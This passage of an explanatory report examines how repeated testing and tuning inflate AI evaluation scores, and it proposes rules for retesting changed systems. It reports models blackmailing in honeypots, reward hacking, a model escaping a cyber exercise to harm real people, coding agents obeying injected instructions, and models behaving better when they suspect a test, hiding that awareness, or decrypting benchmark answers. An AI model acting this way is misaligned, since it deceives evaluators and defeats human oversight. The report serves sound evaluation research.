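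| Behaviour | The model rarely misbehaves | The developer trains the model on situations like those in the test | Testers keep only the situations in which the model misbehaved |

For dangerous capabilities, the winner's curse can work in reverse. In the earlier example of twenty equally good variants with a true accuracy of 70%, the highest score averages 73.8% and the lowest 66.2%. If the questions were about weapons and the developer reported the lowest score, it would understate the model's ability by an average of 3.8 points through chance alone. If some variants were actually better than others, the error would be larger, because a malicious user can choose whatever prompts and tools work best.

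Developers sometimes want a high score. Anthropic uses its Claude Mythos 5.1 model in a product that finds security flaws in customers' software, so a high score on a hacking test is also good publicity.

A developer can also decide what a result means after seeing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, describes a test of the model's ability to run online influence campaigns. A version without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with a higher risk tier. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are sensible, but the second would apply equally to a reassuring score.

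In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) raised a similar problem with the biology tests of the next model, Mythos 5.2. He agreed that the model had not reached Anthropic's higher threshold, but asked for "clarity on what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold".

### Passing on the fifth attempt

Suppose a model misbehaves on 2% of prompts, and it passes a safety test if it gets through 100 randomly chosen prompts without a failure. Its chance of passing is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. After each failed test, the developer rewrites an instruction, which makes no difference, and tests the model on 100 new prompts. The chance that the model passes at least one of five tests is

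1 − (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰)⁵ ≈ 51%

With ten attempts, it rises to 76%.

Each test uses new prompts, so the developer hasn't overfitted to any of them. The error comes from stopping at the first pass and ignoring the earlier failures. The pass can also look like a successful repair because it came after the developer changed something. The five tests together would contain about ten failures in 500 prompts, which matches the true rate of 2%. The pass is misleading only if the developer leaves out the other results, as companies can when they test private variants for a leaderboard.

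### Patching a fixed test

Now suppose the developer uses the same 100 prompts every time. Users send 10,000 different prompts, all equally often, and the model always misbehaves on the same 200 of them. The test contains two of those 200. The developer reads both failures and adds a filter that recognises those exact prompts.

The model now passes all 100 test prompts, but its failure rate across all 10,000 prompts has dropped only from 2% to 1.98%. On the 9,900 prompts outside the test, the rate is still exactly 2%, so the model would again have about a 13% chance of passing a fresh test of 100 prompts.

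A better repair might also help with similar prompts. If each of the two repairs also fixed 49 other prompts, the overall failure rate would fall to 1%. But the old test would show a perfect score after either repair, so the developer couldn't use it to tell which one worked.

### Training on cases like the test

Developers usually try to fix a whole type of failure, not two exact prompts. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines how well this works at Anthropic. In earlier research, some models placed in fictional dilemmas had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The new study used three similar tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Each was a honeypot, a situation that gives the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it.

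Most of the experiments started from two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both had finished their main training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so contamination can't explain how they responded to it.

The researchers first trained directly against the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios, then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant refused the unethical option. This training helped surprisingly little, but it helped much more when the responses also explained why the option was wrong. To get these explanations, they added instructions about ethics when generating the responses and removed the instructions before training.

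The researchers also tried material that looked quite different from the test. In the "difficult advice" data, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text, in tokens | Average misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
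| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two rows have nearly the same score, but the models did not do equally well on a separate automated audit that covers many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misalignment on that audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall result of the experimental models. Kutasov and colleagues call direct training on the test risky because it removes little of the misalignment and makes the rest harder to detect.

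Unlike patches to individual prompts, this training used new scenarios, and the model did behave better in situations of that kind. Another set of honeypots written in the same way would probably have confirmed the improvement. But Anthropic had treated the honeypots as a sign of a much broader problem. In such a case, testers need different kinds of situations as well as new questions.

The same thing happened with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it on artificial honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations very different from those in its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Haiku 4.5 is the only other released model that Anthropic trained this way.

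### Does broader training carry over?

Kutasov and colleagues blame the original failures mainly on a gap in safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools to use. They therefore tried several ways to broaden it:

- They trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs behaving well. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.
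- They added descriptions of tools and more varied instructions to existing safety exercises, although the model never needed the tools. Honeypot results then improved somewhat faster during training.
- They continued training some models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. The benefits of the constitution documents persisted.

These results are encouraging, but the honeypots were not strictly a fresh test. The researchers kept them out of the training data for the broader methods but used honeypot scores to compare many versions of that data. For example, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19% when they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution better. Choosing the best-scoring version could make the final rate look slightly too low, but it could hardly explain a fall from 22% to 1%. The separate audit also supports the advice data.

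The study also provides little evidence about the largest models. Anthropic applied the methods to every model it released from Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements, but it changed other parts of the training at the same time.

Other results on broader training are mixed. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also substantially reduced misbehaviour on such dilemmas by training models on documents about their intended behaviour before the usual alignment training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results with a similar method. One model scored similarly on realistic chat and agent tests whether it was trained on documents about well-behaved AIs or badly behaved ones. *Teaching Claude Why* therefore supports the claim that training on test-like cases can mislead developers more strongly than the claim that broader training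 will reliably work.

Automation makes it easier to optimise directly for a safety score. In August 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which Claude autonomously trained other models to do better on public benchmarks that measure failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Like other automated searches, this approach may find some fixes that work only on the benchmark.

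### Finding the most a model can do

Although adjustment can introduce error, testers have to adjust the prompts and tools when they evaluate dangerous capabilities. A model may fail a task only because it lacks a suitable program or misunderstands the instructions, and a more patient criminal might fix either problem in an afternoon. Testers try to find such improvements first, a process called elicitation.

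Testers also need to remove refusals, since a model that refuses a question about weapons may still be able to answer it. Anthropic therefore tests "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards.

If testers try many harnesses on the same tasks, the best score will be partly luck, but if they use only the first harness, they may badly underestimate the model. They can avoid both problems by dividing the tasks into a development set, which they use as often as they like, and a final set, which they leave untouched until they have finished choosing a harness.

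Suppose testers have 300 hacking tasks and put 200 in a development set and 100 in a final set. They try twenty harnesses on the development set, and the model's true success rate with each is 40%. If the errors are independent, the highest of the twenty scores will average about 46.5%. The testers then freeze the winning harness and run it once on the final set, where it will average 40%. If one harness had raised the true success rate to 55%, it would probably have scored highest on the development set, and most or all of the gain would have appeared again on the final set.

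The final score is less biased but not very precise, since the standard error on 100 tasks is about five points. It also applies only to the harness the testers found, and a better one may exist, so the score estimates a lower bound on what the model can do. If the testers read the failures on the final set and improve the harness again, those tasks become part of the development set, and the testers need new tasks for the next final test.

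Developers can divide behavioural tests in the same way, studying and fixing failures in one set of scenarios and keeping another for the final check. Given *Teaching Claude Why*, it would make sense for the final set to include different kinds of situations as well as new examples of the old ones.

Even specialists can struggle to find the upper limit of a model's ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, and the tests were not hard enough to show where its abilities ended (METR, 2026). Time also limits evaluations. METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 and ran only a few tests, so it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview (METR, 2026). Anthropic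 could also review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

### Fixes and retests in practice

Companies now test models repeatedly during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes evaluating several snapshots, or saved versions, for dangerous capabilities and basing the company's decision on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Including the trend makes the decision less dependent on one lucky or unlucky result. But if early results influence later training, testing successive snapshots also amounts to repeated rounds of adjustment against the same test.

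Anthropic tested the behaviour of Mythos 5.1 throughout the later stages of training. It found that some computer-use exercises had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing passwords and other credentials, and that related cheating had spread to exercises outside the training set. It then checked every exercise in that group and removed the faulty ones from future training runs. This addresses the cause of the failure instead of teaching the model to pass one test, but its full effect can only appear in later models.

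Outside testers have caught problems that internal tests missed. In one cybersecurity exercise, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and gave it access to the real internet. The model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic has since added measures of sandbox escapes and motivated reasoning to its own audit, which should help it catch similar failures. Anthropic may also use future models' scores on those measures to guide development, so those scores will need outside checks too.

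The timing of outside tests also matters. On 9 November, METR (2026) published a summary containing observations, dated 23 September, about an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2. These are useful evidence about the model's abilities, but not about the effect of any changes Anthropic made after that snapshot.

Testers can search for new attacks on a model's safeguards after every fix. The UK government says that AISI works with companies to strengthen their safeguards using its findings. AISI's staff then measure how long they need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The government reports that this time rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, although AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested. A developer can't achieve this increase just by blocking a published list of attacks. But the time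 also depends on the attackers' skill and tools, so one comparison is only a rough guide.

### The same scenarios with a stronger attacker

Anthropic warns in its Fable 5.1 system card that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". In one example from the card, the security company Gray Swan tested whether coding agents would obey malicious instructions hidden in material they read (prompt injection). Its automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan then built a stronger attacker, trained for longer on more varied attacks, and used it in the same scenarios. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting and Anthropic had switched off its extra detectors for such attacks.

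| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% |

Opus 5 went from second best to worst. A buyer who saw only the first column would have had good reason to think Opus 5 was safer than Fable 5.1.

The increases don't measure adaptive overfitting, because the second attacker was stronger and would probably have done better against any model. The new rates may also overstate how often attacks would succeed in ordinary use. Gray Swan trained both attackers on the same 40 scenarios used for scoring, so the attackers could exploit details that a real attacker would not know. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive threat model and a useful stress test.

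The Fable 5.1 result also partly measures the older Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic passes requests to that model when a filter detects possible misuse for hacking. In the second test, Opus 4.8 received about 64% of requests, including every one that led to a successful attack. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but these were not a random sample, since the filter may have removed the most dangerous ones. The combined rate is the relevant one for the product, because users receive answers from both models, but it is weak evidence of how well Fable 5.1 would resist attacks alone.

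Anthropic also kept 110 browser scenarios out of training, which prevents contamination. Without extra protection, 2.6% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1, and none did with the company's strongest safeguards. But the attacks came from earlier tests against Claude Opus 4.7, so an attacker who adapted to Fable 5.1 might do better.

### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone may be testing it. It is a separate problem from adaptive overfitting because it can distort a model's first score, even on fresh prompts. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, more prompts of the same kind will only measure its test behaviour more precisely.

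Suppose a model classifies 80% of the evaluation prompts as likely tests and never misbehaves on them. On the other 20%, it misbehaves 2% of the time. Its overall failure rate on the evaluation will be 0.4%, and it will have about a 67% chance of passing a 100-prompt test with no failures. If it never classifies prompts in ordinary use as likely tests, its failure rate there will be 2%, five times as high.

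Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. However, it disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, expects awareness to become harder to detect as models get better at concealing it.

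Anthropic used tools that examine Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity to measure how often awareness of a test affected what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness influenced a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. The figures were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

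These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 80% for Opus 4.6, because a model can recognise a test without acting differently. Anthropic's measure comes closer to measuring an effect on behaviour, but cheema points out that the company said little about whether the affected choices became better or worse, or by how much. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

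Experiments that change a model's awareness of being evaluated provide more direct evidence. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced that behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence telling the model that its task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added sentence also hinted that behaviour was what mattered, so the models may have cheated less partly because the instruction was clearer.

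Test awareness also makes Sonnet 4.5's results harder to interpret. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model's misalignment rate on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. A talk about that work, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, attributes this to the model becoming much better at noticing tests. Kutasov and colleagues attribute Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate to training on honeypots. Both explanations could be right, since training on thousands of artificial dilemmas may also teach a model to recognise them. In the pre-release audit, Anthropic's researchers altered the model's internal activity to suppress its awareness of being tested.

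According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests after the AISI incident, but Anthropic and AISI have a similar disagreement about whether the reason was improved training or awareness of being tested. A lower rate of misbehaviour on a retest can't settle this by itself, because either one would produce it.

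*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends counting bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In simulated versions of the incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

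A model's awareness that it is being tested can also raise its capability score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a public test of web research, found the encrypted answers and decrypted them. Keeping the answers off the internet would have prevented this, but it would not stop a model from behaving better whenever it notices a test.

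## Hidden and renewed tests in current use

The organisers of a reusable test have to decide who holds the questions, what feedback developers get, how often they may test, and when new questions replace old ones. Kaggle handles this by splitting each competition's questions into a public and a private part, but its competitions last only a few months. AI benchmarks often stay in use for years, so their organisers have had to make other compromises.

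### ARC Prize's three sets of puzzles

ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the puzzle competition mentioned earlier, runs a series of benchmarks called ARC-AGI. In the first two versions, a system sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another and has to work out the rule. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions.

ARC Prize's testing policy describes three sets of tasks. Anyone can download the public tasks. ARC Prize keeps the private tasks for its prize competition and gives very few people access to them. It tests commercial models on the semi-private tasks, which means sending those tasks to the companies' servers. The companies must agree not to retain them, but ARC Prize accepts that some may leak, so it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

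Under the policy, companies should not expect repeated rounds of feedback and improvement, and each score comes from a single run. But the policy doesn't limit how many successive models a company can get tested. ARC Prize's results page lists OpenAI models on five dates between July and November 2026.

ARC Prize also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores. Developers can train on the public tasks, so those scores should be more inflated. If the gap shrinks, the semi-private scores may be becoming inflated too. This check stops working near 100%, where the two scores have little room to differ. On ARC-AGI-1, ten entries since June 2026 share a score of 98.5%.

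When ARC Prize verifies an outside entrant's score on ARC-AGI-2, it requires the public and semi-private results to agree within three points. With only 120 tasks in each set and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 6.5 points, so a system that had overfitted to neither set would fail this check almost two times in three. ARC Prize has matched the difficulty of the two sets closely, which reduces this noise by an unknown amount.

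Secrecy helps less if the hidden tasks closely resemble the public ones. ARC Prize (2025) believes this similarity has let models "overfit" ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not. While solving one task, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC colour for each number, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This strongly suggests the model was trained on ARC material. Such training should also help with new puzzles of the same kind, however, so this isn't evidence of adaptive overfitting.

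The competition results point to real progress on these puzzles. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning score on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Entrants couldn't read those tasks, so inflation is unlikely to explain much of the rise. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, 2026 is the benchmark's last year in an official Kaggle competition.

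### The sealed part of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. OpenAI funded the problem set and has access to many of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known this. In response to their concerns, Epoch AI published *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, which announced a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

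Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes the later arrangement. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had the text of all 290 non-public problems but the solutions to only 237. In Tier 4, the hardest tier, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20. The table shows how many problems GPT-5.4 Pro solved.

| Tier | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch held out the solutions |
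|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

If access to the solutions had inflated the scores, the model should have done worse on the held-out problems. It did worse on them in Tiers 1–3 but much better in Tier 4, and Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. But the held-out sets are small. In Tiers 1–3, the standard error of the difference is about 7.5 points, so the comparison could easily miss ten points of inflation. Even the 30-point difference in Tier 4 has a p-value of about 0.07 on an exact test. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, also showed no sign of relying on OpenAI's access. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that it solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of which were held out.

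Hidden questions can also contain errors that few outsiders can notice. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4. If this figure covers the 41 Tier 4 problems that remain private, the model missed only one. It must then have solved nearly all the held-out problems too, so its score can be only slightly inflated.

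### New questions and unknown answers

LiveBench replaces its questions over time instead of hiding them permanently. When its makers introduced it in 2024, they planned to renew the whole test about every six months and to delay publishing the newest questions. Many questions come from recent material, such as mathematics competitions and news articles.

When organisers replace only some of a test's questions, some of the inflation remains. Suppose tuning has raised a system's accuracy on the old questions six points above what its ability justifies. After the organisers replace half of the questions, the total score is still three points too high. Comparing the old and new halves would reveal the inflation if both were equally hard. But LiveBench's makers also intended to add harder tasks over time, so a lower score on newer questions doesn't necessarily indicate overfitting.

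In a forecasting test, nobody knows the answers when the system is tested. In *ForecastBench* (Karger et al., 2024), systems give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. A developer can still learn from one round how to do better in the next, but can't adjust the system to fit the current round's answers.

The disadvantages are that feedback arrives late and that many questions may depend on the same events, so a forecaster who is wrong about one war or recession can lose marks on dozens of questions. Suppose a round has 1,000 questions, with 20 on each of 50 topics, and the marks on any two questions about the same topic have a correlation of 0.1. The formula for the brain recordings on Kaggle then gives an effective size of about 345 questions.

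### Practice prompts and official prompts

AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons, tests how often chatbots give unsafe answers to prompts about hazards such as violent crime and self-harm. Developers can use a set of practice prompts to learn what kinds to expect, but MLCommons bases the official result, one of five grades, on a separate hidden set.

This arrangement also makes overfitting measurable. Suppose a system answers 2% of 12,000 practice prompts unsafely and 3% of 12,000 official ones. The difference is about five standard errors, so chance can't plausibly explain it. If MLCommons had randomly divided one pool of prompts into the two sets, the likely cause would be tuning to the practice set.

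Reporting a grade instead of an exact failure rate gives developers less to adapt to, much as the Ladder does. A company can still submit slightly different systems until one gets a better grade by luck, so the number of official attempts matters.

The table compares the five approaches.

| Test | Who holds the questions | Feedback | How often a developer may test | When questions change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
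| ARC-AGI, semi-private set | ARC Prize, but companies' servers process them | A published score | When ARC Prize agrees, with one run per configuration | A new version about once a year |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, with partial access for OpenAI | A published score, and solutions to some problems for OpenAI | As often as it likes, for OpenAI on problems it has | Last revised in June 2026 |
| LiveBench | The organisers at first, then everyone | Questions and answers after publication | As often as it likes on published questions | Regularly |
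| ForecastBench | Everyone, but nobody has the answers | A score after the events | Once per set of questions | Every round |
| AILuminate | MLCommons holds the official prompts | A grade on the official prompts | As often as it likes on the practice prompts | With new versions |

### One model with two scores

These rules control the questions, but the harness can affect a score just as much. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in his review of the model.

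The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves as it plays. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the previous model at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
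| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort changes scores a lot with the standard harness and very little with the adapted one, so a score is hard to interpret unless the harness and effort level are reported with it.

The adapted harness grew out of a dispute over an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports that the model scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes turning on one setting that retains reasoning and another that condenses old material. ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings in its official scores to keep comparisons fair. It has since decided to publish both kinds of score, with labels.

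GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is 92 points above GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores come from different harnesses. On ARC Prize's own harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, about 55 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, and the adapted harness added the other 37. Similar settings only tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, so GPT-6 Astra needed much more than a better harness to get close to 100%. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, therefore overstates the harness's effect.

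The 30-point difference for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't prove overfitting. Keeping earlier reasoning helps in many long tasks, and a real improvement in the harness would also raise the score on new games. OpenAI did respond to feedback from the test, investigating the settings because GPT-5.6 Sol scored so low. However, two on-off settings allow only four combinations. Even on a test of 50 independent games, choosing the luckiest of four equally good combinations would add only about seven points.

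### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. In each task, a model gets a description of a real problem in one of 12 public Python projects and has to change the code to fix it. Automated tests, which the model can't see, then check the result. Some tasks in the original SWE-bench were unclear or impossible, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original tasks, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500. SWE-bench Verified became a standard part of model announcements.

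In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

First, many automated tests reject correct solutions. The record score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of them had serious flaws. One task required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned. Other tests checked for features the description hadn't asked for.

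These flaws affect about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If passing any of those tasks required inside knowledge, a perfect programmer without it would score about 84%, not far above the record. The share of flawed tasks may be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit the tasks that o3 solved reliably.

The second reason is contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included information about a later version of the software, which had introduced a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task did not clearly specify.

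Faulty tests and contamination make each other worse. A model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce function names that the task doesn't state, so it can pass a faulty test that a better programmer would fail. A small lead near the top of the leaderboard could therefore come from memorization. OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination had added, and its audit did not test for adaptive overfitting, which would have required fresh tasks.

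Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it had found less contamination there, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

### When the leading models all score the same

A benchmark also becomes less useful when it can no longer separate the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call this saturation. Their paper, from the machine-learning conference ICML, covers 60 text benchmarks and compares the best score on each, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

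saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / (standard error of the difference)

The index is near 1 when the five scores are too close to distinguish and near 0 when they are far apart. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of the benchmarks. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't rely on secrecy alone to keep a test useful. Larger tests tended to be less saturated.

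The comparison included 56 public benchmarks but only four private ones, so it could easily have missed a large benefit from secrecy. If the index, which runs from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.4 among private benchmarks, the standard error of their average would be 0.2. The advice is sensible, but there is little evidence for it.

The number of saturated benchmarks also depends on an unusual way of calculating the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on 10,000 questions. Their formula gives an index of 0.78, which counts as high saturation. With the ordinary formula, the gap is about five standard errors and the index is almost zero. When the researchers tried the ordinary formula, the benchmarks stayed in a similar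 order, but only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation category, out of five.

Saturation differs from overfitting. If five models score 98% on both a reused test and fresh questions, the test is saturated but none of the scores is inflated. If their scores instead range from 60% to 75% and would all fall by five points on fresh questions, every score is inflated but the test still separates the models. Hiding the questions can reduce inflation, but models can still improve until they all score near the maximum. Akhtar and colleagues note that saturation can therefore be a sign of success.

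They also suggest that repeated optimisation against a fixed test pushes the top scores together. This is plausible, but their data can't establish it. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Rules for medical software

Developers of medical AI often have far less test data, because each case may need a confirmed diagnosis. This makes it tempting to use the same cases again whenever the software changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has addressed the problem since 2012 in its guidance on programs that mark suspicious areas in medical images. It recommends that companies that want to reuse test data should:

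- draw the cases at random from a larger collection that grows over time
- set a small, fixed limit on how often they use any one case
- retire cases from outdated equipment or procedures
- keep developers away from the cases and give them only summary results
- log every use, including who had access and what the results were.

This guidance is not legally binding, and it lets companies set the exact limit on reuse. It is still stricter than most AI benchmark policies, because it asks companies to track how often they have used each case. US law now also lets the FDA approve a plan for future modifications in advance, including how the company will test them.

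*Test Data Reuse for the Evaluation of Continuously Evolving Classification Algorithms* (Gossmann et al., 2021) examines how companies can reuse medical data safely. It adapts Thresholdout to AUC, a common measure for diagnostic software. In simulations, this method reduced the inflation from repeated testing but added some noise to the results.

Thresholdout needs a lot of data, so Feng and colleagues designed a method for smaller samples in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022). Like the Ladder, it restricts what the developer learns from each test. If each test returns only "approved" or "rejected", any strategy the developer follows can lead to at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 different modifications over five rounds. With exact scores on 500 cases, there could be about 63 billion in the fifth round alone.

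The simplest way to keep the total risk of a false approval below 5% would be to divide it equally among the 31 modifications. Each would then need a p-value below about 0.16%, and many good updates would fail. Feng and colleagues instead use procedures that transfer an approved modification's share of the allowed risk to later ones, which gives good updates a better chance of approval.

A device in daily use can also produce fresh test data. Feng's *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) describes a repeating cycle in which the company proposes a modification and freezes it, an automatic procedure updates its approval using the latest patient data, and the device collects another batch. Each batch collected after the freeze is a fresh test of the modification.

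But patients and equipment may change between batches. Feng shows that if successive batches never differ by more than V on a suitable measure, a modification's average error can rise by at most V from one batch to the next. Over ten batches it could rise by up to 10V, so even an unmodified device eventually needs another test.

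## Proposed rules for re-evaluating a changed system

The FDA's guidance on reusing medical test data has no close counterpart for general-purpose AI, so developers mostly decide for themselves how to retest a system after changing it. A re-evaluation rule sets in advance how testers will score each changed version and what anyone may conclude from the result. The six rules below are proposals.

For example, a company might sell a system that answers tax questions and produce about two new versions a week, or roughly 100 a year. Its customers want evidence that the system answers at least 80% of such questions correctly.

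1. Log every run and every change. The company saves a copy of each version and records what it changed, why, and every score, including those of abandoned versions. Without a log, a model that misbehaves on 2% of prompts has an even chance of passing at least one of five 100-prompt tests, and outsiders see only the pass.
2. Fix the harness, the metric and the pass mark before the first official run. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 depending on the harness, so a company that chooses its harness afterwards is partly choosing its score. A new harness counts as a new version.
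3. Separate the development questions from a final set, and have an outside organisation hold the final set. The company may study the development questions as much as it likes. When Hu and Tang's self-rewriting systems tuned on 16 questions, their scores ended up 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy. The holder draws both sets at random from one pool, so that neither is harder.
4. Limit the feedback from the final set to "pass" or "fail". The boosting attack needs only approximate scores, so rounding them is not enough.
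5. Retire the final set after the first pass, after 100 rounds or on a fixed date, whichever comes first. Its questions then become development questions. ARC Prize reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, which shows how heavily entrants can use a set that has no budget.
6. Report all rounds. On Chatbot Arena, a reader can't tell whether a model's first rating belongs to the only variant or to the best of 27. The holder publishes every score, but only after retiring the set, because earlier publication would give the company the feedback that rule 4 withholds.

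The third rule resembles the SIREN method of Zhang and colleagues, who also freeze their candidates before scoring them on separate questions. Here, however, the company can submit another version afterward.

The pass mark on the final set has to be higher than the 80% that customers want. If scores are accurate to within two points, a pass mark of 82% ensures that a passing system has a population score of at least 80%. A system with a population score of 81% will probably fail, and the company can count on passing only if the population score is about 84% or higher.

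### How many questions the final set needs

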